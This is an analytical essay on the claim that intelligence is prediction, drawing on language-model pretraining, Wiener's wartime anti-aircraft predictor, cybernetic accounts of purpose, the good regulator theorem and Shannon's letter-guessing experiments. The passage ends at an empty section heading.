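# Intelligence as Prediction: The Argument from Cybernetics and Social Life, and the Objections to It

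## What it means to say that intelligence is prediction

The prediction thesis is the claim that intelligence and prediction are the same thing. It goes further than the idea that prediction helps produce intelligence. If it is true, a language model that predicts text well enough is intelligent, not merely imitating intelligence. In the 1860s, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz treated prediction as central to how the mind works. The fullest recent statement of the thesis is *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), a book by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded the Paradigms of Intelligence research group at Google. The journal Antikythera carries the text online.

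Agüera y Arcas came to the thesis through a surprise at work. In the book's opening pages, Antikythera's *Introduction*, he recalls that in 2015 his team began building the software that suggests the next word on Android phone keyboards. Researchers then regarded text prediction as "AI complete", meaning that doing it properly would require solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence. Some words are easy to predict, such as the one after "Humpty". Others require arithmetic (the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies) or a guess at what friends would do for a woman who has not gone outside since her dog died. The researchers thought an intelligent machine would predict words well, but they did not expect that training a machine to predict words would make it intelligent.

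In 2021 Agüera y Arcas began talking to LaMDA, a large language model that Google Research had trained on text from the internet. It could hold an interesting, if imperfect, conversation. He recalled in an interview with Gabrieli Buchet for an MIT seminar series that LaMDA could also write a short working program that was not in its training data, or tell a joke and explain why it was funny.

### Tokens, pretraining and the Turkish nurse

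A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model acquires this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Using a large body of human-written text, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probabilities it gives to the tokens that actually come next. The usual penalty, log loss, grows as the probability given to the actual token falls. Later stages include fine-tuning, in which engineers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as dialogues, and reinforcement learning, in which the model acts and the algorithm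 adjusts it towards actions that earn more reward. Google pretrained LaMDA and then fine-tuned it for dialogue.

According to Agüera y Arcas, nobody trained the language model LaMDA to translate. *Transformers*, his eighth chapter, published by Antikythera, describes what happened when he gave it a Turkish sentence. LaMDA first replied that it was not good at languages. When he insisted, it produced "The nurse put her hand in her coat pocket", which is correct except that the Turkish does not specify that the nurse is a woman.

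His explanation starts from Word2Vec, a much simpler predictive model from 2013. Word2Vec represents each word by a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, which it learns by guessing a missing word from its neighbours. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar numbers, and relations between words become directions. For example, subtracting the numbers for "king" from those for "queen" and adding those for "man" gives a point whose nearest word is "woman". Turkish and English speakers mostly describe the same world, so the two vocabularies form clouds of points with roughly the same shape. To a first approximation, translating means shifting one cloud onto the other.

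The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it was at work in LaMDA is a single awkward exchange that he reports himself. A multilingual collection of web text may also contain translated passages that nobody labelled. It seems fairly clear that nobody set translation as a task, but it is unclear how many examples of translation were in LaMDA's training data.

He had expected general intelligence to need some extra structure in the code, and was most impressed that it seemed not to. He thinks the Transformer, the type of neural network behind LaMDA, has no such structure and is simply well suited to training on a very large scale. He therefore credits the task of prediction itself.

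### The argument from language

The eighth chapter turns this experience into an argument with three premises:

1. Intelligence serves to predict what will happen, including what one will do oneself, from what one has sensed and done so far.
2. Human language is a code rich enough to represent everything that people perceive and do, from the concrete to the abstract.
3. In dealings with others, language is also an all-purpose means of action.

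The claim about representation rests on what people use language for. People have words for hunger and danger because these things matter socially, and they can combine words to report a plan, a memory or another person's mistaken belief. Asking for the salt at dinner illustrates the claim about action, because the speaker gets the salt moved without touching it. People can ask for anything they can describe.

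Together, the premises are meant to show why LaMDA's behavior is unsurprising. A system that predicts language predicts, in coded form, the whole range of human perception and conduct, and it acts when it outputs the words it predicts. Agüera y Arcas concludes that such a system will "appear—or be—intelligent".

Most of the dispute is about the difference between those two verbs. Even if language *can* represent everything, a model may not recover all of it from text. The first premise is about predicting one's own actions, but the text used in pretraining records other people's actions. Explaining the purpose of intelligence also leaves open what intelligence is, a question Agüera y Arcas answers with a general view about minds.

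### Functionalism and the artificial kidney

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Agüera y Arcas illustrates it with an imaginary implant, a small object packed with carbon nanotubes that works as a patient's kidney for a hundred years. It is a kidney because of the work it does in the body, not because of its atoms. Other materials might have served as well, and the patient would not care what it was made of. He made a related point about real kidneys to Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, saying that a rock broken in half becomes two rocks, but half a kidney is no longer a working kidney.

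Agüera y Arcas traces the approach to Alan Turing, whose 1950 imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a person under questioning. If a function can be separated from the material that carries it out, then, in the words of a Long Now Foundation essay, "imitation is the real thing". Agüera y Arcas adds that if someone says a system looks intelligent on every available test but is not really intelligent, no test could check that claim.

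Some opponents can accept all this about kidneys and still hold that there are right and wrong ways to carry out the computation. The older school of AI, for example, held that reasoning requires explicit manipulation of symbols. The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar worry with a thought experiment in which a gigantic table stores a reply for every possible conversation. The table would give all the right outputs, but few people would call it intelligent. Agüera y Arcas can answer that he judges a model by how well it generalises to new cases, and a table generalises very poorly.

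A harder problem is that a functional definition can leave out part of the function. A dialysis machine filters the blood, as a kidney does, but healthy kidneys also release a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells, and many dialysis patients need a drug to replace it. Functionalism by itself does not establish whether prediction is the whole function of intelligence, which would make a predictor like the nanotube implant, or only part of it, which would make a predictor like the dialysis machine.

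### Four claims about prediction

People who say that intelligence "is all about" prediction may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Training a system to predict is a good way to make it intelligent | Systems trained this way stop improving well short of intelligence |
| Necessity | Nothing is intelligent unless it predicts | An intelligent system that makes no predictions |
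| Sufficiency | Anything that predicts well enough is intelligent | An excellent predictor that is plainly not intelligent |
| Identity | Intelligence and prediction are one and the same | Either of the two counterexamples above, or grounds for thinking that the two always go together and are still distinct |

The success of language models directly supports the method claim, which is that training a system to predict is a good way to produce intelligence. Someone can accept this claim without accepting that intelligence is prediction, just as they can accept that exercise builds muscle without thinking that muscle is exercise.

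An obvious counterexample to the sufficiency claim is the tide table, which predicts the height of the sea a year ahead but has no intelligence. A defender of the claim will reply that predicting "well enough" must mean predicting well across a very wide range of subjects. The old idea of AI-completeness supports this reply, since a machine that could fill *every* blank correctly would need arithmetic, common sense and some grasp of other people's feelings. But real predictors are imperfect, and the argument doesn't show how close to perfection they must come. A model can fill many of the easy blanks with stock phrases. Agüera y Arcas also limits the range himself, claiming that next-word prediction contains all the tasks a person can do at a keyboard, which excludes physical tasks such as walking the dog.

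To say that intelligence is prediction is to claim more than that the two always occur together. In a stock example from philosophy, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart is not the same thing as having kidneys. Similarly, even if every intelligent thing predicted and every good general predictor were intelligent, it would take a further argument to show that intelligence and prediction are the same thing.

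The main advocates do not all make the same claim. In *On Intelligence* (2004), the engineer Jeff Hawkins proposed a memory-prediction theory of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. The neocortex looks much the same throughout, and Hawkins inferred that it runs a single procedure everywhere. Its regions form a hierarchy. Each region stores sequences of patterns, and when a familiar sequence begins, it sends a prediction of what comes next to the regions below. If the prediction is correct, only a short label for the sequence passes upwards; otherwise, a fuller report passes upwards until it reaches a region that can interpret it. The theory makes prediction central to mammalian intelligence, which supports the necessity claim at least for mammals. It does not imply that any good predictor would be intelligent, because it also relies heavily on the hierarchy and the stored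 sequences to explain intelligence.

Predictive-processing theorists hold that the brain keeps a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict what it will sense next, and revises the model when the prediction fails. In active inference, a related theory, organisms also act to make their predictions come true. Agüera y Arcas credits two predictive-processing theorists, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Andy Clark, with arguing vigorously that prediction is fundamental to intelligence. But in Antikythera's *Preface* he lists Seth's 2021 book among those that deny that AI is "real" intelligence. If he reads Seth correctly, a person can regard prediction as fundamental to minds and still deny that predicting makes a machine intelligent.

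Agüera y Arcas asks whether intelligence is a side effect of solving prediction or whether the two are "actually equivalent", and he answers that they are equivalent. Gabrieli Buchet calls this the "strong predictive intelligence hypothesis". The publisher's description on Penguin Random House's page for *What Is Intelligence?* contains a weaker claim, that prediction is "fundamental" to intelligence, the brain and life. A reader could accept that and still reject the book's main claim of equivalence.

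He also told Crockett that the success of language models powerfully vindicates the predictive-brain hypothesis. That conclusion seems premature. The models show that one kind of system can do a great deal by learning to predict, but we need evidence from neuroscience to determine whether brains acquire their abilities the same way.

### Predicting, and influencing what one predicts

Agüera y Arcas does not always define intelligence in the same words. In the preface he writes that "predictive modeling is intelligence", but a few paragraphs earlier he defines it as the ability to "model, predict, and influence one's future". In a talk at Harvard he likewise spoke of the ability to predict and influence the future, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025).

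Adding "influence" to "predict" changes what the thesis covers. A weather model predicts the weather but doesn't influence it. To influence *its own* future, a system needs a future of its own, a way to affect it, and presumably a reason to steer it one way rather than another.

He treats these as one definition, because he uses "prediction" in a wide sense that includes action. His second chapter, Antikythera's *Survival*, applies this idea to a bacterium. X stands for the events that the bacterium senses outside itself, such as food molecules docking on its surface. H stands for its hidden internal state, such as how much food it has left, and O for its outputs, such as swimming straight ahead or tumbling to face a new direction. On this account, the bacterium has a model of the joint probability P(X, H, O), which is how likely each combination of the three is. Because the model also predicts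 the bacterium's own actions, the same model that predicts food gives the next move. The bacterium takes a probable action, the action changes what it senses, and the cycle starts again from the longer history.

Agüera y Arcas prefers this account to one based on reinforcement learning, which he thinks presupposes an oracle that assigns rewards. In his account, evolution selects among models instead. If a bacterium's model gives a high probability to starving, the bacterium acts accordingly and starves. The surviving lineages are those whose models predict that they will stay fed.

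This is an ingenious way to get purpose out of probability, but it relies on natural selection as well as prediction. A bacterium that expects to starve, and does, has predicted correctly, so the two lineages can be equally accurate. The difference between them is that selection favours the one that stays alive. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar addition in the interview with Gabrieli Buchet, where he says that brains exist to predict the futures that would follow from different actions and to pick the better one. A probability distribution ranks futures only by how likely they are, so picking the better one requires some other standard.

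The difference between the two senses of prediction is clear when we compare a language model's pretraining with its use. During pretraining, the text already exists, so the model's guesses don't change the next word. The model's output affects what it sees next only in use, when that output becomes part of its input and people respond to it. This feedback loop is essential to Agüera y Arcas's account. In *What Is Intelligence?*, a public conversation with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, he explains that by calling people next-token predictors he means that they model what they can act on, in a cycle where their behaviour changes what they see next.

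The definition is attractive in its wide sense because it describes living things well and excludes tide tables, but pretraining is prediction in the narrow sense. A defender who uses the wide sense to answer objections about agency, and then offers pretraining as proof, has switched senses. Anyone who tests the thesis on a particular machine must first decide whether the machine has only to predict what happens or also to influence it.

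### A training objective is not a description of a mind

People who use the phrase "just a next-token predictor" usually think the description rules out intelligence. Agüera y Arcas accepts the description but objects to the "just". In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues instead that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

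Alexander compares AI training to human evolution and learning. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, and those genomes build brains that learn largely by predicting their next sensations. AI companies play evolution's role by choosing their models' learning algorithms, the most powerful of which is next-token prediction. A person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction or her next sensation. Similarly, a network that learned arithmetic by predicting tokens need not do arithmetic by using statistics about which tokens tend to follow which.

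He supports this with Anthropic research on how its model Claude predicts the end of a line of text. The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a helix-like curve in a six-dimensional space, and that it makes comparisons by what amounts to rotating such curves. This internal procedure is nothing like a lookup of word frequencies, even though the task is next-token prediction.

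We cannot infer from the training objective alone that a model does not think, just as we cannot infer from natural selection that people do not. We also cannot infer that the model does think, because training a system to predict may produce either a rich model of the world or a collection of shortcuts, and only examining the trained system can show which. Alexander says only that the inside "probably" looks like a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and change, and the line-break study concerns one small skill.

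His argument supports the prediction thesis less than it may seem. If reproduction shaped human thought without making it a form of reproduction, then prediction could have shaped thought without making it a form of prediction. Alexander's levels are consistent with the method claim. To establish the identity claim, Agüera y Arcas has to show that what the trained system does, including carrying the one, is itself prediction.

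## The anti-aircraft predictor and the cybernetic account of purpose

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a machine to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, so that gunners could aim there. The machine never reached a battlefield, but the work led Wiener to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, on which Agüera y Arcas builds much of his case. The machine is a good first test of the prediction thesis because it predicts only in the narrow sense of estimating a position, and people decide what to do with the estimate.

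### Aiming at a future position

An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target, the historian of science Peter Galison told Najafi in *The Ontology of the Enemy*. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers two kilometres in 20 seconds, so a gunner who aims at its current position misses by that distance.

The obvious remedy is to multiply the aircraft's velocity by the shell's flight time and aim that far ahead. This works if the aircraft flies perfectly straight and the instruments measure its motion perfectly. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report to the American defence research committee that paid for the work, explained why neither condition holds. Air currents and the pilot's unsteadiness disturb even a careful attempt at straight flight, and the people and instruments tracking the aircraft add errors. The longer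 the shell's flight, the more these errors matter. If the trackers misjudge the speed by 2 metres per second, a shell that takes 20 seconds to arrive will be 40 metres out.

Pilots under fire also swerve on purpose. But according to *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015), Bigelow, who was a pilot himself, told Wiener that air resistance and the strength of the airframe limit what a pilot can do. An aircraft's recent movements therefore give some information about its next ones.

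Wiener first designed an electrical network that approximated a pure shift forward in time. He tested it on the differential analyser, a calculating machine built by Vannevar Bush. The forecasts were good on straight stretches, but the network overshot enormously whenever the track turned a corner. A less sensitive network overshot less but forecast less accurately. Wiener concluded that he needed the best compromise between accuracy and stability, and he turned to statistics to find it.

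### The best linear forecast

To call one compromise the best, Wiener needed a measure of error. He chose the mean square error, the average of the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. He knew that this was a poor measure of gunnery, but kept it because he could do the mathematics with it. He wrote that a shell that bursts 100 yards from an aircraft is as useless as one that bursts a mile away, yet the mile-wide miss counts for far more in the average. He also assumed that any burst within about 40 yards destroys the aircraft, so reducing an error from 20 yards to 15 gains nothing. The committee added a footnote calling the first point too strong, since more distant bursts can do damage.

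His method relies on autocorrelation, which is computed by multiplying each measurement in a series by the measurement a fixed number of steps later and averaging the products. A high average means that the series tends to stay on the same side of its mean over that interval. A linear forecast is a weighted sum of past measurements, and the autocorrelations determine which weights minimize the mean square error.

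The simplest case shows how accurate such a forecast can be. Let x be the aircraft's present sideways deviation from its average course, and suppose that deviations k seconds apart have a correlation of a^k, where a is between 0 and 1. If the forecast for k seconds ahead is c times x, its mean square error is the variance of the deviations times (1 − 2c·a^k + c²). This error is smallest when c equals a^k, which leaves a share 1 − a^(2k) of the variance unexplained. Earlier measurements don't help in this case, because the present one already contains everything a linear forecast can use.

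With a = 0.9, and deviations that are typically 100 metres, the formula gives these results:

| Seconds ahead | Forecast as a fraction of the present deviation | Unexplained share of variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 19% | 44 m |
| 5 | 0.59 | 65% | 81 m |
| 10 | 0.35 | 88% | 94 m |
| 20 | 0.12 | 98.5% | 99 m |

The best linear forecast of the aircraft's position 20 seconds ahead is hardly better than assuming the aircraft will be back on its average course, which needs no statistics. Better electronics could not have changed this, because the limit comes from the signal. The aircraft's steady forward motion remains easy to predict, but a simple straight-line method predicts that too.

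The value 0.9 is only an illustration, and real flight paths have more complicated correlations. Wiener's general method could handle these as long as the statistics of one stretch of flight resembled those of the next. He described whether they did as a question of fact, and the usefulness of any such method depends on the answer.

### The trials

Wiener and Bigelow first tested their method on people in a laboratory. Clockwork moved a guide light across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second light. Bigelow deliberately made the task too hard by using a control that set the second light's speed instead of its position and had a misleading feel. Wiener wrote that the purpose was to generate curves resembling an aircraft's track, though Malapi-Nelson describes the operators as stand-ins for gunners. A circuit adjusted to the autocorrelations of earlier runs then predicted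 the movements in a new run.

The predictor astonished the visitors from the research committee. George Stibitz, who supervised the project, wrote in his diary that the instrument's behaviour was "positively uncanny" when it predicted one second ahead. In the same entry, quoted by Malapi-Nelson, he wrote that his colleague Warren Weaver was threatening to saw through the table legs to look for hidden wires. Galison told Najafi that the predictor never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and that data from one person were of little use for predicting another.

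In 1942 the Army's anti-aircraft board gave Wiener and Bigelow the records of two flights, courses 303 and 304, from Camp Davis in North Carolina. For course 303, Wiener took the aircraft's position at one-second intervals and analyzed the rhythms in its movement. He found few movements with a period of about 13.5 seconds, and took this gap as the boundary between the slower motion of the aircraft and the quicker errors of the people tracking it. He then calculated weights that turned the latest position and the ten before it into a forecast 20 seconds ahead, the lead time the guns needed.

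According to the catalogue summary of Wiener's report, his optimal method gave no substantial improvement over the memory-point method, which draws a straight line from a stored earlier position through the present one and extends it. The most important rival method came from the engineer Hendrik Bode and his group at Bell Laboratories, who calculated the aircraft's future direction from its previous positions without Wiener's statistics. Wiener's method did only marginally better than Bode's on recorded tracks, and it required much more complicated equipment.

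The theory also assumed a very long record of the target's past, but gunners could track an aircraft for only a few seconds before they had to fire. By November 1942 even Bigelow believed that the method had no practical application to gunnery at that time. The committee ended the project in January 1943. Wiener protested that two flights were too few for a fair comparison and called for a test of ten or a hundred. He was right about the sample, but more flights would have measured the small advantage more precisely without necessarily making it larger.

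In *Cybernetics*, the third chapter of Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas calls the gun controller "vaporware". That is a fair description of the weapon, but the laboratory predictor did run. He also observes that linear methods of this kind are hard to improve on when the goal is fixed, events are fast and measurements are noisy. This helps explain how a much simpler device could come so close to the optimum.

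As Galison explained to Najafi, Wiener concluded from the demonstrations that a machine that could predict a pilot's actions had captured all there was to the pilot's intention. The trials are weak evidence for this. Over one or two seconds, a person's movements mostly continue those already under way, so a circuit can forecast them without any information about what the person is trying to do. An intention such as reaching a particular city becomes apparent over minutes or hours, and the forecasts were already failing at 20 seconds.

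### Purpose as negative feedback

The project "was not a success", Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, the use of the gap between a present state and a goal state to reduce that gap. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study animals and machines in the same way, by recording what goes into them and what comes out and leaving their internal structure aside. They sorted behaviour by a series of divisions, each of which splits one branch of the division before it:

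| What they divide | One branch | The other branch |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviour | Active: the object supplies the energy itself | Passive: a thrown object |
| Active behaviour | Purposeful: an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal | Random: no goal |
| Purposeful behaviour | With feedback, or "teleological": a target-seeking torpedo | Without feedback: a frog striking at a fly |
| Behaviour with feedback | Predictive: a cat running to where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

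In this scheme, a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not work towards a final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does, and it uses signals from the target to correct its course. The frog's strike is too quick to correct, because it ends before nerve impulses could travel from eye to brain to muscle.

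Predictive behaviour can be classified by order. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, of both the target's path and the stone's. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher-order prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues suspected that rats and dogs have nervous systems that cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this might account for part of the difference between humans and other mammals. They gave no experimental evidence, and their examples leave out the harder problem of predicting an opponent who is also predicting what the predictor will do.

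They had better evidence for their account of how feedback goes wrong. A machine steering towards a moving light may turn too far, then turn back too far the other way, in growing swings, until it misses the light altogether. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, show much the same pattern. When one of them lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. The three authors suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback that guides deliberate movement. The comparison was more than an analogy, because a doctor could check whether the tremor had the form the theory required.

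The essay also answered an old objection to teleology, the explanation of things by their purpose. Many scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Feedback works through present causes. The torpedo turns because of the current difference between its heading and the direction of the target.

### The thermostat and the sunrise

Agüera y Arcas begins with a thermostat, which compares the temperature of a room with a set value and turns the heating on or off. The best possible thermostat, he argues in Antikythera's chapter, would also look ahead. Suppose the set value is 20 °C and the room is at 19.5 °C shortly before sunrise. An ordinary thermostat turns on the heating. The radiators stay warm after the heating switches off, the sun adds more heat, and the room becomes too hot. A thermostat that took the sunrise into account would leave the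 heating off and let the room stay slightly cool for a while.

He presents the 1943 essay as a general statement of this point, and says that it "perfectly articulated" the hypothesis that the brain is a predictor. His quotation joins several of its passages and adds in brackets that "purposeful" means "teleological". Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished the two words, using "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback. More importantly, they held that purposeful behaviour need not involve prediction. The amoeba pursues its goal by feedback, but they saw no evidence that it predicts anything.

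Like the amoeba, an ordinary thermostat makes no forecast. Neither does the centrifugal governor, which Agüera y Arcas offers as a simple machine with a goal. A steam engine's shaft spins the governor's two weights. When the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The governor responds only to the engine's present speed.

He could reply, using "prediction" in his wide sense, that the governor's construction embodies an expectation that closing the valve will slow the engine. But the engineer had that expectation. If a mechanism is a predictor just because someone built it to work, then a door spring predicts that the door will be open, and we learn little about purposeful things from the claim that they predict. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar complaint about Wiener's cybernetics, which he calls so general that it was "nearly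 tautological". Its demonstrations were also modest. In 1949 Wiener's students built a motorised cart called Palomilla that more or less followed a torch along a corridor, and shook back and forth when they turned up the feedback. Agüera y Arcas says that the cyberneticists offered a thermostat in practice, and that they had largely ignored memory and learning.

The sunrise example shows that prediction can improve control, which nobody disputes. It also helps distinguish prediction from control. One resident may want the house at 17 °C and another at 22 °C. Their thermostats can use the same forecast of the morning sun but will still act differently, because the residents chose different temperatures.

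### Taylor's objection

In 1950 Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected that the 1943 definition of purpose excluded nothing and had nothing in common with the word's ordinary meaning. Galison described Taylor's examples to Najafi. A clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve counts as purposeful under the definition, because it reaches a definite relation in time to another event. A brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by counts too. Rosenblueth and his co-authors had used the roulette wheel as their example of a machine without purpose, but by their definition anyone could give it a purpose by fixing a lead weight to the rim.

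In Galison's summary of their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener were willing to call a crooked roulette wheel purposeful, but distinguished it from guided missiles and anti-aircraft predictors because the wheel is passive and the other machines are active. Wiener also insisted that humans, as objects of scientific enquiry, are no different from machines.

This reply is hard to reconcile with their own classification, which makes purposeful behaviour a kind of active behaviour and so leaves no room for a wheel that is both passive and purposeful. They could have made a stronger defence by relying on feedback. A target-seeking torpedo steers back when it is pushed off course, while a falling brick pushed sideways lands somewhere else. If purpose requires this kind of correction, Taylor's clock, brick and wheel are not purposeful, but neither is the striking frog, which Rosenblueth and his colleagues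 wanted to count as purposeful.

Feedback from the goal cannot fully explain purpose, even in ordinary human cases. A woman may search her house for keys that a friend has taken to work. Her search has a purpose, but the keys are not there to send her signals. A defender of the feedback account can answer that she compares what she finds in each drawer with her idea of the keys. That seems right, but it makes her purpose depend on something inside her, and the 1943 method set aside what is inside the object.

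Taylor made a related point in a rejoinder, that an agent does not have to observe his own behaviour to infer his purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues had partly conceded this in 1943. They defined purpose by how an outside observer may interpret behaviour, but then defended the concept as based on our awareness of voluntary activity, such as deciding to drink a glass of water.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

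Agüera y Arcas writes that Wiener and his colleagues explained purpose by giving the apparatus an internal model of part of the world, which it uses to guide its behaviour. They had granted that complex prediction needs a suitable internal organisation, but they did not define purpose in terms of a model. The idea is closer to a theorem that two other cyberneticists, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, published in 1970 as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a title that became a slogan. If the slogan were literally true of anything that controls its surroundings, it would help to show that intelligence requires a world model, but the theorem establishes much less.

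Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in any of several states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator produces a response, which may be partly random and may depend on the state. The state and the response together determine an outcome. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

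The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in any given state.
2. Several responses may lead to that one outcome. The regulator can then use one of them every time and drop the rest, without affecting the results.
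3. What remains is a rule that assigns a single response to each state of the system.

Conant and Ashby's theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator follows a rule in which the state of the system fully determines the response. They call such a rule a model. For a heater, it might be "high when it is cold outside, low when it is mild, off when it is hot".

The rule need not resemble the system in any interesting way. If a house is so well insulated that it stays at 20 °C in all weathers with the heater off, the simplest optimal regulator leaves the heater off permanently, which makes it a "model" of the weather with only one state. The theorem also does not require the regulator to remember or forecast anything, since the response depends on the current state. Low entropy means only that the outcome is steady, so a regulator that keeps the house at 5 °C all winter does as well by this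 standard as one that keeps it at 20 °C.

In *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) restate the theorem for modern AI. They treat a good regulator as a compressed world model whose states would ideally match the system's one to one. This ideal is stronger than what the 1970 proof establishes, because the rule in that proof may assign the same response to many states. They combine the theorem with Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs about as much variety as the system it regulates. A regulator with three states will miss distinctions in a system with six. If the regulator has twenty states and the system only three, most of the regulator's states correspond to nothing.

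They also question how far good regulation can extend. One of their examples uses the mathematics of a sandpile, which builds up quietly and then collapses in avalanches of very different sizes. If a system's signals arrive in similar bursts, each one drives the regulator away from equilibrium, and it can recover only if enough time passes before the next. This is a reasonable warning about applying the theorem to irregular, real-world systems. Wiener had met a version of the problem when his first network overshot at every corner.

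Alicea and colleagues propose, more radically, to drop purpose altogether. They point out that much behaviour looks purposeful when it isn't, and recommend viewing intelligence as "embodied non-purposeful good regulation". Yet they still describe good regulation as progress towards a target, which they label G. They avoid attributing a purpose to the regulator, but they still need something to determine the target.

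### The predictor does not choose its target

Suppose Wiener's predictor had perfectly forecast an aircraft's position 20 seconds ahead. A gun crew could have used the forecasts to shoot the aircraft down, and a friendly fighter pilot could have used them to meet it and escort it home. The forecasts would be equally accurate in both cases, and nothing in them would favour either use.

People supplied the purpose from outside. The gun crew chose which aircraft to track. Wiener chose mean square error as the measure of a good forecast, although he knew it did not match what the gunners wanted. If engineers had connected the predictor to a gun and used feedback to correct the aim, the whole apparatus would have had a purpose in the 1943 sense. It would still have aimed at any aircraft the crew selected, including one of their own.

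Agüera y Arcas's account of the bacterium suggests how a goal can arise without an engineer, since natural selection keeps the lineages whose predictions lead them to food. The anti-aircraft predictor's survival, by contrast, did not depend on whether the shells hit, and more accurate forecasts would not have given it a reason to prefer a hit to a miss.

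## Shannon's guessing game and the training of language models

Wiener scored a forecast by its distance from the truth. Text has no such distance. If the next letter is Q, a guess of P is no closer than a guess of A. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who had founded information theory three years earlier, instead measured how much information each new letter gives a reader who already knows the letters before it. Developers train language models on a closely related measure, so researchers can test numerically whether intelligence grows as prediction improves.

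### The guessing game

In the first experiment in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon asked a subject to guess a short passage they had never seen, one letter at a time, with the space counted as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, he gave the correct letter and the subject went on to the next. The subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69%. Most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where many continuations are still possible.

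Shannon then copied out the passage with a dash for every correct guess, so that only the missed letters remained. He pointed out that this reduced text contains as much information as the original. An identical twin of the subject, who always made the same guesses, could rebuild the whole passage from it, because a dash means the guess was right and a printed letter replaces a wrong one. Two people who share a predictor therefore need to send only its mistakes, and a better predictor makes the message shorter.

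In another version, the subject kept guessing until he found the right letter, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. The subject needed one attempt for 79 of the 102 symbols and two attempts for 8. Shannon also varied how much text the subject could see, using extracts from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Subjects who knew the previous 100 letters guessed the next one on the first attempt 80 times in 100.

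### From guesses to bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A letter chosen at random from 27 carries about 4.76 bits. Letters in English text carry much less, because they can be partly predicted from the earlier letters. Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, the average number of bits per letter that remain once a reader knows what came before.

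The number of attempts does not determine the entropy exactly, because it shows the order in which a reader tries the letters but not how probable each one is. Suppose a reader finds 80% of letters at the first attempt and the other 20% at the second. This record could come from a text in which every letter has one candidate with a probability of 80% and another with 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. It could also come from a text in which 60% of the letters are certain and the other 40% are even choices between two candidates. Each even choice has an entropy of one bit, so the average is only 0.4 bits per letter.

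Shannon proved that for an ideal guesser the entropy must lie between two such extremes. If q₁ is the share of letters found at the first attempt, q₂ the share found at the second, and so on, then

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

With 100 letters of context, his data gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

The range is rough. The proof of the lower bound assumes a guesser who always tries letters in the correct order of probability. No person does this, though Shannon thought another source of looseness in the bound more than compensated. He also had to smooth counts from small samples. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney recalculated the bounds from Shannon's figures, and his different smoothing raised the upper bound from 1.24 to 1.43. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, object that Shannon used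 only one subject, and repeated the experiment with many more people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. Their subjects divided their money among the 27 symbols, and a winning stake paid 27 times its value. Someone who always puts half her money on the correct letter multiplies her capital by 13.5 at each step. Perfect prediction would multiply it by 27, twice as much, so she is one bit per letter short of perfect prediction. Researchers can infer from the bets how probable a person thinks each letter is, which they cannot do from guesses alone.

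### Log loss and compression

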